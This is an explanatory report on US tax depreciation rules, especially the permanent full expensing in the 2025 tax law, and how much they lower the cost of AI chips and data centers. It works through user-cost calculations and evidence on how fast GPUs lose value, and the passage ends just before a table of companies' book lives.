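# Tax depreciation rules and the pace of investment in AI computing

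## How tax depreciation works and what a data center can write off

Tax depreciation is the schedule on which a tax code lets a business deduct the cost of a long-lasting asset, such as a machine or a building, from its taxable income. Governments have often changed these schedules to encourage investment, usually by letting companies deduct the cost sooner. The most generous version, which economists call full expensing, lets a company deduct the whole price of an asset in the year it starts using it. In July 2025 the US Congress made full expensing permanent for equipment through Public Law 119-21, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (the "2025 tax law"). Technology companies were by then spending heavily on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), and the chips and servers in them count as equipment. Whether the rule has sped up that spending depends partly on how much of a data center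 it covers.

### Why wages come off at once and equipment over years

A company that pays an engineer $200,000 this year deducts the full amount this year, because it has received all the benefit of the work by December. A server bought for the same amount earns revenue for several years. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), whose staff estimate the cost of tax bills for Congress, gave the standard reason for spreading the deduction for such an asset, which is to match its cost with the income it helps produce. The deductions begin when the company places the asset in service, meaning that it is ready and available for use, so the company can't deduct chips while they are sitting in a warehouse.

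A faster depreciation schedule changes when a company takes its deductions, and therefore when it pays tax, but not the total it can deduct. The Congressional Research Service's *The Section 179 and Section 168(k) Expensing Allowances* (2024) gives an example in which a corporation buys a $10 million asset and earns $10 million a year before depreciation for six years, taxed at 21 percent. Under full expensing, it pays no tax in the first year and $2.1 million in each of the next five, for a total of $10.5 million. On the ordinary five-year schedule, it pays between about $1.4 million and $2.0 million every year, and the total is again $10.5 million. (The published table gives $8.5 million for the ordinary schedule, but this is an arithmetic error, since the company has $50 million of taxable income either way.) With full expensing, the company can use the money it would otherwise have paid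 in tax until the later payments are due.

That equality depends on the tax rate staying the same over the period and on the company having profits to deduct from. It still holds if the company sells the asset early. If a company has already deducted the full price of a server and then sells it for $300,000, the whole $300,000 is taxable income, so its net deductions equal the server's net cost.

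### Tax, book and economic depreciation

Public debate about AI chips often confuses three measures of depreciation. Tax depreciation is the legal schedule just described. Book depreciation is the expense a company records in its published accounts, based on its own estimate of how long the asset will be useful. Economic depreciation is the actual fall in the asset's market value as it ages or as better models come out.

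Suppose a company buys a $1 million server and could resell it two years later for $500,000. Economic depreciation over the two years is $500,000. If the company assumes a five-year life and equal yearly charges in its accounts, book depreciation over the same period is $400,000; if it assumes six years, book depreciation is about $333,000. Under full expensing, the company deducts the full $1 million on its taxes in the first year.

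Investors who dispute whether a cloud company should write off its servers over four years or six are therefore arguing about reported profit, since the answer does not change the company's tax deduction. The Joint Committee on Taxation notes that the immediate write-off still applies even under the corporate alternative minimum tax, a separate tax on very large companies that starts from book profits. The gap between book and tax figures can also weaken the incentive. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason some eligible companies did not claim faster write-offs is that their managers cared more about accounting profit, which the write-off does not raise.

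Economic depreciation, an asset's true loss in value, is the benchmark for judging whether a tax schedule is generous. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) explains that if deductions matched this loss, the effective tax rate on an investment paid for with shareholders' money would equal the statutory rate. It treats even the ordinary US schedule as faster than the estimated loss in value for business assets in general, but how quickly AI chips lose their value is much less settled.

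### The ordinary schedule, and what a bonus does to it

The ordinary US system is the Modified Accelerated Cost Recovery System (MACRS), set out in § 168 of the Internal Revenue Code. It puts computers in a five-year class. Each year the company deducts 40 percent of the remaining cost, twice the rate of equal deductions over five years. A "half-year convention" treats everything bought during the year as if it had arrived at the midpoint, so the first deduction is 20 percent of the price instead of 40 percent. The second is 40 percent of the remaining 80 percent, or 32 percent of the price, and the third is 40 percent of the remaining 48 percent, or 19.2 percent. The company switches to equal deductions over the time left once those would be larger. Because the first year counts as half a year, the last half-year of deductions falls in a sixth year.

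Bonus depreciation, the provision in section 168(k), sits on top of this. The company first deducts a set share of the price, then runs whatever is left through the MACRS schedule. For a $1 million purchase of computers the deductions are:

| Year | MACRS alone | 50 percent bonus | 100 percent bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $320,000 | $160,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $192,000 | $96,000 | $0 |
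| 4 | $115,200 | $57,600 | $0 |
| 5 | $115,200 | $57,600 | $0 |
| 6 | $57,600 | $28,800 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

At a 21 percent tax rate, first-year tax falls by $42,000 under MACRS alone, by $126,000 with the 50 percent bonus and by $210,000 with full expensing. Over six years the reduction is $210,000 in every case. Under MACRS alone, a company already deducts more than 70 percent of a computer's cost within three years, which limits how much an immediate write-off can add.

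Bonus depreciation makes a larger difference for equipment put into service late in the year. The half-year convention does not apply to the bonus, so servers put into service on December 30 qualify for the same full deduction as servers put into service in January. Under MACRS alone, a company that puts more than 40 percent of its year's equipment into service in the last three months must use a stricter convention, which reduces the first-year deduction on a computer put into service in that quarter to 5 percent.

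Small firms have a separate allowance, section 179, with a limit of $2.5 million. The limit shrinks once a company's purchases pass $4 million and reaches zero at $6.5 million, so the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, cannot use it.

### The bonus rate since 2001

Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002 as a remedy for a weak economy and reached back to cover purchases from September 2001. It then raised, dropped, restored and extended the provision many times. The Congressional Research Service gives the legislative history, and the IRS's *2003 Tax Changes* (2004) confirms the date of the first increase. For most equipment the rates ran as follows:

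| When the company acquired the asset and placed it in service | First-year share |
|---|---:|
| September 2001 to May 5, 2003 | 30% |
| May 6, 2003 to the end of 2004 | 50% |
| 2005 to 2007 | none |
| 2008 to early September 2010 | 50% |
| September 9, 2010 to the end of 2011 | 100% |
| 2012 to September 27, 2017 | 50% |
| September 28, 2017 to the end of 2022 | 100% |
| 2023 | 80% |
| 2024 | 60% |
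| In service in 2025, acquired by January 19, 2025 | 40% |
| In service in 2026, acquired by January 19, 2025 | 20% |
| In service from 2027, acquired by January 19, 2025 | none |
| Acquired and in service after January 19, 2025 | 100%, with no end date |

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 set both the 100 percent rate and the phase-down that followed. Certain aircraft and assets with long production times got an extra year at each step. Without the 2025 tax law, the rate would have reached zero in 2027 and computers would have returned to the plain MACRS schedule.

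The first-year deduction for AI hardware depends on whether the company acquired it after January 19, 2025. Notice 2026-11 (IRS, 2026) applies the rule that a company acquires an asset no later than the day it signs a binding written contract for it. If a cloud company signed such a contract for $1 billion of servers in December 2024 and put them into service in November 2025, it would get the old 40 percent bonus plus ordinary depreciation on the rest, or $520 million in the first year under the half-year convention. If the servers went into service in 2026, the first-year deduction would be $360 million. If the company had signed in February 2025, it could deduct the full $1 billion.

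A contract is binding only if it is enforceable under state law and does not limit damages to a specified amount. If an order is not binding, the company generally acquires the asset when it has paid or incurred more than 10 percent of the cost. If the company builds the asset itself, the acquisition date is when significant physical work began. A company that began building a large piece of equipment before the cutoff can still elect the full write-off for eligible components that it bought or started making afterward.

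Congress passed the law in July 2025 but applied it to purchases from January 20. A company that ordered chips that spring received the larger deduction, but the law could have influenced the order only if the company expected it to pass. A company may also decline the bonus for a whole class of property in any year. For the first tax year ending after January 19, 2025, it could choose a 40 percent bonus instead of 100 percent, which would appeal to a business with little profit to offset.

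In 2022, before the AI boom reached its present size, technology companies claimed $152.3 billion of the $1,160.6 billion in bonus depreciation claimed by all businesses, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation. This broad category includes telecommunications, chipmaking and software publishing as well as data processing and web hosting. The committee's staff estimated that the permanent 100 percent rate would reduce tax revenue by $362.7 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2034. Much of that tax is postponed rather than forgiven, though under a permanent rule each year's new purchases postpone more tax.

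### Which parts of a data center qualify

Bonus depreciation applies to property with a MACRS recovery period of 20 years or less, which includes a data center's equipment but not the building itself.

Chips and servers are easy to classify. The Internal Revenue Code defines a computer as a programmable electronic device with a central processing unit, and the five-year class covers both computers and auxiliary machines designed to work under that unit's control. An AI server fits because it has a central processor alongside the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic. Some networking gear may not fit the definition as well, but this makes little difference under full expensing, because equipment with no class of its own goes into the seven-year class, which is still well within the limit. Used equipment can also qualify if the buyer has not used it before and does not buy it from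 a related company.

Power and cooling equipment is harder to classify because much of it is physically part of the building. Treasury's regulation on structural components (section 1.48-1(e)(2)) treats central air conditioning, wiring and plumbing as part of the building, but makes an exception for machinery installed solely to meet the temperature or humidity requirements of other machinery. There is therefore a good case for treating chillers that serve only the server hall as equipment, but not the air conditioning in the offices next door. Similar reasoning supports treating backup generators and electrical gear dedicated to the servers as equipment. Ownership also matters because regulated utilities cannot use bonus depreciation. The local power company therefore cannot immediately write off a substation it owns, even if a data center is the substation's only customer.

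The shell (the foundations, walls and roof) is nonresidential real property. Its owner deducts the cost in equal amounts over 39 years, or about 2.6 percent a year. Land cannot be depreciated. A $100 million shell that opens in January gives its owner a first-year deduction of roughly $2.5 million.

Companies commission cost segregation studies because of this gap between 39 years and one year. Engineers go through a project's drawings, specifications and invoices and assign each cost either to the building or to equipment. If a study of a $100 million construction contract traces $40 million to power and cooling systems that serve only the computers, the owner deducts that $40 million at once and spreads the other $60 million over 39 years. The first-year deduction is then about $41.5 million instead of $2.5 million. The study provides evidence for legal categories that already apply but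 that a single construction bill would not show, and auditors can challenge its conclusions.

Refitting an old building can get better tax treatment than putting up a new one. Improvements to the interior of an existing nonresidential building fall into a 15-year class and so qualify for the full write-off, except for enlargements, elevators, escalators and changes to the internal structural framework. A company that turns a warehouse into a server hall may immediately deduct interior work that it would have to depreciate over 39 years in a new building. Real estate investment trusts, a common legal form for commercial landlords, often cannot do this because, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, they commonly opt out of the limit on interest deductions and so lose the bonus on these improvements.

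The other large restriction applies to equipment used mainly outside the United States, which falls under a slower depreciation system with equal yearly deductions and no bonus. A company using a computer abroad deducts 10 percent of the cost in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the sixth. The slower system also applies to property financed with tax-exempt bonds and to imported property covered by an executive order.

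### The new write-off for factory buildings

The 2025 tax law added section 168(n), which lets a company deduct the full cost of a US building at once if the building is used in manufacturing, refining, or agricultural or chemical production. Construction must begin after January 19, 2025 and before 2029, and the building must enter service after July 4, 2025 and before 2031.

A data center does not appear to meet the test. The IRS's *Interim Guidance on Special Depreciation Allowance for Qualified Production Property* (2026) defines manufacturing as materially changing physical goods to create a new physical item for sale, rent or lease. A chip factory does that when it turns silicon wafers into processors, but a data center produces computing services, which are not physical items. Congress also excluded space used for research and for software development, which would rule out much of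 what AI companies do in their buildings even if computing services counted as a product. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law allows full expensing for manufacturing structures but leaves the treatment of commercial buildings unchanged.

So the provision helps AI computing from the supply side, by making it cheaper to build chip plants in the United States. If the owner of a qualifying factory converts the building to another productive use within ten years, such as housing servers, part of the earlier deduction becomes taxable income. A landlord who leases a factory to an unrelated manufacturer generally cannot claim the deduction.

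### State taxes

States with their own corporate income taxes decide for themselves whether to accept the federal deduction, which delays their revenue as it does the US Treasury's. Many refused in the early 2000s. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2007 study by Matthew Knittel of the Treasury Department, who found that take-up of the bonus among ordinary corporations ranged from only 54 percent in 2002 to 61 percent in 2004. Knittel's explanation was that many companies had losses and so no tax to reduce, and that the state refusals deterred many others from claiming the bonus even on their federal returns.

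A company in a state that does not allow bonus depreciation has to keep two depreciation schedules for the same machine. On a $1 million server, it might deduct $1 million from federal income in the first year and $200,000 from state income. If the state tax rate is 6 percent, the company pays $48,000 more in state tax that year than it would with the bonus. The federal bonus saves it $168,000 more in first-year federal tax than MACRS alone would.

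## What an immediate write-off is worth on an AI chip

The gain from full expensing is what a company can earn on the tax it postpones. To measure it, economists first calculate the present value of the ordinary deductions, then how much an immediate deduction lowers the yearly cost of using the chips.

### What later deductions are worth today

The present value of deductions, written z, is what one dollar of tax deductions spread over future years is worth now. It is the sum

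z = D₀ + D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + …

where D₀ is the share of the price that the company deducts in the year of purchase, D₁ the share it deducts a year later, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the company requires on its money. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, used this formula with a 7 percent rate to study how US companies responded to bonus depreciation. At the same rate, the MACRS deductions on $1 million of chips come to:

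| Year | Deduction | Worth today |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $320,000 | $299,000 |
| 3 | $192,000 | $168,000 |
| 4 | $115,200 | $94,000 |
| 5 | $115,200 | $88,000 |
| 6 | $57,600 | $41,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $890,000 |

So z is 0.89 under MACRS. Under full expensing it is 1, because the company deducts the full price immediately. The difference is 11 cents of deductions per dollar spent, which saves 2.3 cents of tax at a 21 percent rate. Full expensing is worth about $23,000 on $1 million of chips. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors full expensing, reaches the same figure in *How Expensing for Capital Investment Transforms Project Economics* (2026), which puts the cost of waiting at 2.32 percent of the price for a five-year asset.

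This is much less than the extra $168,000 the company saves in tax in the first year, most of which it pays back over the following five years.

When a company deducts only a share θ of the price at once and puts the rest through MACRS, the present value is

z = θ + (1 − θ)z₀

where z₀ is the MACRS figure. With the 40 percent bonus that the 2025 tax law replaced, z is 0.934. Going from there to full expensing adds 1.4 cents per dollar, or $14,000 on the $1 million purchase. That is the right comparison for what changed in 2025, while plain MACRS is the right one for what would have applied from 2027.

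### From the deduction to the cost of using a chip

A chip is worth buying if it earns at least its user cost of capital, which is the yearly rent that would just compensate an owner for holding it.

Without taxes the rent is easy to derive. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* starts with an investor who can either leave money in the bank or buy a machine, rent it out for a year and resell it. If both choices are to pay equally well, the rent must cover the interest the investor gives up plus the machine's loss in value:

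c = p(r + d)

Here c is the user cost, p is the price of the asset, r is the required return and d is economic depreciation, the share of its value that the asset loses in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year. Then $1 million of chips must earn $370,000 a year, of which $70,000 goes to the company's investors and $300,000 makes up for the loss in value.

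A tax on profits changes this in two places. It lowers the real price of the chips, because each dollar spent brings deductions that save tz in tax, where t is the tax rate. The company's net outlay is p(1 − tz), both on the first purchase and on the replacements it buys as the chips wear out. The tax also takes a share t of the rent, so the company keeps only (1 − t)c. Setting what it keeps equal to what it must cover, and dividing through by (1 − t), gives the formula that the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson made standard in 1967:

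c = p(r + d)(1 − tz)/(1 − t)

The last part, (1 − tz)/(1 − t), holds everything that depreciation rules can change. Chodorow-Reich (2026), in *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes*, calls it the "tax term". For chips at a 21 percent tax rate it works out as follows:

| Tax treatment | z | Tax term | Yearly user cost of $1 million of chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MACRS alone | 0.890 | 1.029 | $380,800 |
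| 40 percent bonus | 0.934 | 1.018 | $376,500 |
| Full expensing | 1.000 | 1.000 | $370,000 |

Full expensing lowers the tax term from 1.029 under MACRS to 1, which cuts the user cost by 2.8 percent. Compared with the 40 percent bonus, it cuts the user cost by 1.7 percent. For equipment in general, Chodorow-Reich puts the drop in the tax term from no expensing to full expensing at roughly 2.5 percentage points, close to the 2.9 points for an AI chip.

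With full expensing, the tax drops out of the formula. The government in effect pays 21 percent of the price through the deduction and then takes 21 percent of the income, as a partner with a 21 percent stake would. A project that just breaks even before tax therefore also breaks even after tax.

By the same formula, a small change elsewhere would cancel the benefit. If Nvidia or another supplier raised chip prices by 2.9 percent, the user cost would return to its level under MACRS. The same would happen if the chips lost 31.1 percent of their value a year instead of 30 percent, or if investors required a return of 8.1 percent instead of 7 percent. Estimates of all three are uncertain by more than these amounts in a market where new chip designs arrive every year or two.

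The example treats the price of new chips as constant and puts all loss in value into d. Chirinko (2002), in *Corporate Taxation, Capital Formation, and the Substitution Elasticity between Labor and Capital*, warns that falling computer prices can have a large effect on the user cost, so d has to include what an owner loses when better or cheaper chips come out. Strictly, r should be net of inflation in the first part of the formula, while z should be calculated at the full market rate because the tax code does not adjust deductions for inflation. This correction would change the dollar amounts but not the 2.8 percent, since (r + d) is the same before and after the tax change.

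The formula also leaves out the deduction for interest, which lowers the cost of borrowed money. Chodorow-Reich calculates that including the deduction would reduce the average user cost of corporate equipment only from 0.189 to 0.184 per dollar, and that the deduction matters much less for changes in depreciation schedules than for changes in the tax rate. A more serious assumption is that the company has enough taxable profit to use its depreciation deductions as soon as it can claim them. That is reasonable for a profitable hyperscaler but doubtful for a young company that is losing money.

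### How the answer changes with the discount rate and the tax rate

The write-off's value rises with the discount rate and the tax rate. At a discount rate of zero it would be worth nothing, because a dollar deducted in year six would be worth as much as a dollar deducted today. The next table repeats the chip calculation, comparing full expensing with MACRS alone. The 26 percent column uses roughly the combined federal and state rate for a company that pays a 6 percent state tax, in a state that allows the same deductions. The 35 percent column uses the federal rate before 2018.

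| Discount rate | z under MACRS | Gain per dollar at 21% tax | Fall in user cost, 21% tax | 26% tax | 35% tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 0.95 | 1.1 cents | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.92 | 1.7 cents | 2.1% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 7% | 0.89 | 2.3 cents | 2.8% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 3.1 cents | 3.8% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 15% | 0.79 | 4.3 cents | 5.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut the federal rate from 35 to 21 percent, which halved the effect of full expensing on the user cost of a chip. In Zwick and Mahon's example, from before the cut, 50 percent bonus depreciation on $1 million of computers was worth $20,000, or 2 percent of the price, almost as much as full expensing is worth now.

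The choice of discount rate is harder to settle. In *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances* (1987), the economist Lawrence Summers argued that companies should discount depreciation deductions at a low rate because they are nearly certain. A company with steady profits elsewhere will get its scheduled deductions even if a new data center never brings in revenue. On this view, the company should use the after-tax interest rate on a safe bond. If government bonds pay 4 percent, that rate is about 3.2 percent for a company taxed at 21 percent, and an immediate write-off lowers the chip's user cost by less than 1.5 percent.

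Summers surveyed the chief financial officers of 200 of the largest US corporations and received 95 usable replies. Only 6 percent of these companies discounted different parts of a project's cash flow at different rates. The rest applied one rate to everything, including the depreciation deductions. The rates ranged from 8 to 30 percent, with a median of 15. Summers doubted that competition would correct this practice, and considered capital budgeting rules a fair guide to what managers actually do.

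The survey dates from 1985, when interest rates and expected inflation were higher, so a 15 percent hurdle rate was less demanding then than it would be today. Summers treated it as roughly 10 percent after inflation. With inflation at 2 percent, the equivalent would be about 12 percent, and at that rate full expensing would lower the user cost of chips by 4.4 percent. Muresianu, who also uses 7 percent, calls that rate conservative compared with the cost of capital that companies report. So the 2.8 percent figure could be too low for a company that applies one high hurdle rate to everything, and it is about double the correct figure for one that follows finance theory.

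### Why a building would gain five times as much

By comparison, the owner of a data center deducts the cost of its shell in equal amounts over 39 years. At a 7 percent discount rate, and counting the first year as half a year, z is only 0.35, so the delay removes about two thirds of the deductions' value. If Congress allowed full expensing for the shell, the owner would gain 13.6 cents per dollar spent on it, and the user cost would fall by 14.7 percent.

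The gap follows from how long the deductions take to arrive. Under MACRS the average dollar of deductions on a chip comes 1.8 years after the first-year deduction. For the building it comes 19.5 years after. An immediate write-off can only remove a delay, and for chips there is little delay to remove. Other equipment falls in between:

| Type of property | z under MACRS | Gain per dollar from full expensing | Fall in user cost against MACRS | Fall against 40 percent bonus |
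|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five-year (chips, servers) | 0.89 | 2.3 cents | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Seven-year | 0.85 | 3.2 cents | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 15-year | 0.66 | 7.2 cents | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| 39-year building, if it qualified | 0.35 | 13.6 cents | 14.7% | 14.7% (buildings had no bonus) |

The tax schedule determines these percentages, regardless of how long the asset actually lasts. If chips lost half their value every year instead of 30 percent, $1 million of them would have a user cost of about $587,000 under MACRS and $570,000 under full expensing, again a 2.8 percent drop. In practice, an asset's schedule usually tracks its lifetime, because Congress gave short schedules to assets that wear out quickly.

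The Congressional Research Service explains the same pattern by how long an asset lasts. The yearly cost of a short-lived asset is mostly its loss in value, so a given cut in the tax on the investor's return reduces the total by less than it would for a long-lived asset. In the chip example, the required return is only $70,000 of the $370,000 yearly cost.

Its estimates for the 2025 tax law are a useful check, because they come from a fuller model that includes taxes on shareholders and lenders and a mix of debt and equity. They compare the new law with the 2025 rules that it replaced. For corporations, the user cost changed as follows:

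| Asset | User cost per dollar under prior law | Change under the 2025 tax law |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equipment | 18.9 cents | −2.5% |
| Purchased software | 77.8 cents | −1.7% |
| Manufacturing buildings | 10.5 cents | −15.5% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 9.7 cents | −0.1% |

The 15.5 percent for manufacturing buildings is close to the 14.7 percent from the simple formula. The 2.5 percent for equipment is close to the 2.4 percent for seven-year property. It is larger than the 1.7 percent for chips because the category combines computers with machinery and other goods that companies deduct more slowly. The agency publishes no separate figure for computers, and applying its equipment average to AI chips would somewhat overstate the effect. Data center shells fall under commercial buildings, for which almost nothing changed.

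### One figure for a whole data center

The effect on a whole data center depends on its mix of these assets. In the Tax Foundation's case study of a $1 billion data center, 65 percent of the cost is five-year property, 8 percent is 15-year property and 27 percent is the 39-year building. With those shares, full expensing of the equipment is worth 2.1 cents per dollar of the whole project compared with MACRS. The building doesn't qualify. If it did, the total would be 5.8 cents, and the building would account for nearly two thirds of that.

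Each part of the project counts toward its user cost in proportion to the part's yearly cost, because a dollar of chips costs more to use for a year than a dollar of concrete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, models a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It converts purchase prices into annual costs at 24 cents per dollar for servers and networking and 13 cents for facilities. At those rates, chips and servers are 65 percent of the price of the Tax Foundation's project but 77 percent of its yearly capital cost. An immediate write-off lowers the whole project's user cost by 2.6 percent compared with MACRS and by 1.6 percent compared with the 40 percent bonus.

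An AI data center probably has a different mix. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The other $14 billion covers mechanical and electrical equipment, the building, construction labor and land. A company may be able to write off the cooling and electrical systems at once, as the accounting firm BDO notes in *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. The following estimates put the qualifying part in the 15-year class, which is a generous assumption because a shorter class would gain less:

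| Assumed mix of costs | Fall in user cost against MACRS | Against 40 percent bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tax Foundation: 65% chips and servers, 8% 15-year equipment, 27% building | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Epoch AI, half of other costs qualify: 68% hardware, 16% 15-year equipment, 16% building and land | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Epoch AI, all other costs qualify: 68% hardware, 32% 15-year equipment | 3.9% | 2.4% |

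The last row is an upper limit, since no owner can deduct land. For an AI data center at a 7 percent discount rate, a reasonable estimate is about 3 percent against MACRS and a little under 2 percent against the law that applied in early 2025. The evidence on how much more a company would build in response comes from earlier changes in the bonus rate.

### The same benefit as a rate of return

Muresianu measures the effect differently, through a project's internal rate of return. This is the discount rate at which the project's future cash flows are worth exactly what it cost, and a company will normally go ahead if it exceeds the minimum return it requires, called the hurdle rate. Muresianu built 15 hypothetical projects and calculated the return on each under several tax rules, holding revenue and operating costs fixed. Five of the projects and the average across all 15 are shown here:

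| Project | MACRS, no expensing | 2025 tax law | All costs expensed when placed in service |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data center | 9.77% | 10.56% | 11.24% |
| Chip factory | 12.46% | 13.53% | 13.53% |
| Natural gas power plant | 11.93% | 13.13% | 13.35% |
| Supermarket | 9.86% | 10.32% | 12.24% |
| Budget hotel | 9.45% | 9.55% | 11.01% |
| Average of all 15 | 11.74% | 12.62% | 13.16% |

The data center gains 0.79 percentage points from the 2025 tax law, slightly less than the average project but enough to clear a 10 percent hurdle rate. The gas plant gains 1.2 points because most of its cost is in 15-year property. Under these assumptions, the law does more for an independent company building a power plant than for the data center that buys the electricity. The chip factory's gain of 1.07 points includes the effects of the new write-off for manufacturing buildings and the faster deduction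 of research costs.

A gain of 0.79 points on a return of 9.77 percent is consistent with a 2 or 3 percent fall in user cost, even though it is proportionally larger. In the chip example, a company that kept earning $380,800 a year after the switch to full expensing would see its return rise from 7 to 8.1 percent. The benefit is about $10,800 whether it is measured as a higher return or a lower user cost. That is a much larger fraction of the return than of the chips' total yearly cost, most of which is their loss in value.

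The Tax Foundation also tested the effect of lowering a project's operating margin by half a percentage point. This reduces the data center's return by about 0.13 points. At that rate, a fall in the margin of roughly three points, or $6.7 million on yearly revenue of $220 million, would cancel the whole gain from the 2025 tax law. Higher electricity prices or lower prices for computing could easily cause such a fall.

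This project only partly resembles an AI data center. Chips and servers are its largest cost, and its owner replaces them in years 8 and 13, about every five years. But the Tax Foundation describes a cloud company that sells storage and computing to businesses and whose revenue stays level after inflation for nearly two decades. Prices for AI computing are far less predictable, and the building's 27 percent share of the cost looks high next to Epoch AI's figures. The model also assumes that the owner has ample profits elsewhere, and it leaves out interest deductions and the corporate alternative minimum tax. Muresianu took the costs from industry sources, not from any company's internal projections, and cautions against applying one project's result to an entire industry.

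Muresianu also compares against plain MACRS. The earlier 40 percent bonus already provided about 40 percent of the benefit, so the 2025 tax law added closer to half a percentage point to the return.

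## How long AI chips last and whether the write-off is a subsidy

Supporters of full expensing say it removes a tax penalty on investment, while opponents call it a subsidy. The two sides largely agree on what the rule does but compare it with different tax systems.

### Two kinds of neutral tax

An income tax is neutral if it takes the same share of the return on every investment, which requires deductions that match economic depreciation. A cash-flow tax is instead neutral in the sense that a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing with it, because the company deducts all its spending at once and then pays tax on everything that comes in.

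Suppose a company buys $1 million of chips that lose 30 percent of their value each year and earn $370,000, a 7 percent return before tax. Under an ideal income tax, the company deducts the $300,000 loss in value, pays 21 percent of the remaining $70,000 and keeps $55,300. That is 5.5 percent of its $1 million, so tax has taken 21 percent of the return. Under full expensing, the company saves $210,000 in tax when it buys the chips, so it invests only $790,000 of its own money. Each year it spends $300,000 on new chips to maintain the value of its stock, deducts that from the $370,000 and pays tax on the rest. It again keeps $55,300, but that is 7 percent of $790,000, the same as the return before tax, so the effective tax rate is zero.

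Full expensing is therefore a subsidy compared with economic depreciation but neutral compared with a cash-flow tax. For these chips, deductions that tracked economic depreciation would have a present value of d/(r + d), or 0.81 per dollar. Compared with that, full expensing gives the company an extra 4.0 cents per dollar spent, of which MACRS alone provides 1.7 cents. Compared with a cash-flow tax, MACRS is a penalty of 2.3 cents per dollar spent.

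People who call the write-off a subsidy are using the income-tax standard, even if they don't say so. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* lists bonus depreciation among the federal subsidies that Congress should repeal or roll back. Senator Ron Wyden's white paper (2026) includes it among the incentives that Congress could easily remove from new data centers. The Congressional Research Service applies the standard more explicitly, treating the statutory rate as the effective rate that accurate depreciation would produce and a negative effective rate as a subsidy.

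Analysts at free-market think tanks defend the cash-flow standard. York argues in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA*, written for the Tax Foundation, that spreading out deductions overstates a company's profits and so penalizes the return it needs to break even. Michel (2026) argues more broadly in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the Cato Institute, that policies open to businesses in general, such as sales tax exemptions for their inputs, move the tax code toward a more neutral base.

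Bonus depreciation is open to businesses in general, which counts against calling it a favor to AI in particular. A farmer buying a tractor gets the same write-off as a cloud company buying servers. But the US system differs from a true cash-flow tax because most buildings don't qualify for the write-off, and because companies can also deduct interest, which a cash-flow tax would normally not allow. For investments paid for with shareholders' money, the Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate at 7.8 percent on assets that companies fully expense and 26.8 percent on commercial buildings. The current rule therefore favors chips over buildings, even though it may be neutral between buying chips and not buying them.

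### How fast AI chips lose value

The size of the subsidy under the income-tax standard depends on economic depreciation. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) assumes that office and computing equipment loses 27.3 percent of its value a year, a figure from a 1981 study. The record for AI chips is much shorter, though it now includes six years of data on one widely used model.

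Physical failure does not seem to limit how long AI chips stay in use. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites replacement records from the Delta supercomputer, whose operators replaced 0.36 percent of their Nvidia A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s. These rates are rough because they rest on six replaced cards in total, and the H100 record covers only 146 days. A Meta training run on 16,384 H100s had a much higher rate of about 9 percent a year, but Meta was counting interruptions to the job, and most memory errors need only a restart. Google Cloud kept one older Nvidia model in service for nine years after its launch.

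Rental prices for AI chips have fallen much faster than the chips have failed. Amazon first rented out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 the chip rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, which Zeoli calculates as a fall of 18 percent a year. The H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in mid-2023 and $2.75 in September 2026, a fall of about 29 percent a year. Owners' income after power and hosting, which cost roughly $0.40 an hour, fell by around 21 percent a year on the A100 and 31 percent on the H100.

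The decline was uneven. One-year contracts for the H100 fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The current price is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the same period in October. H100 rents were rising again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

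Resale prices have also swung widely. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, above the $25,000 to $40,000 price of a new one, and that prices then dropped sharply. A chip can evidently gain value when new ones are scarce and lose it quickly when supply recovers.

Zeoli also estimates that an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server, earns $32,500 after running costs in the first year, $17,800 in the second, $14,700 in the third and about $12,000 in each of the next three. If the chip is worthless after six years and future earnings are discounted at 7 percent, the value of the remaining earnings falls by about 28 percent a year over the first three years. This is close to the government's old figure for computers. A loss of 20 to 30 percent a year fits the market evidence so far, although a shortage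 has kept recent prices up and there is hardly any record for the newest chips.

### The dispute over book lives

Companies' published accounts assume that servers last longer than they once did. According to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, the large cloud companies used to write servers off over three or four years and now commonly use five or six. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, gives the figures from their latest annual reports:

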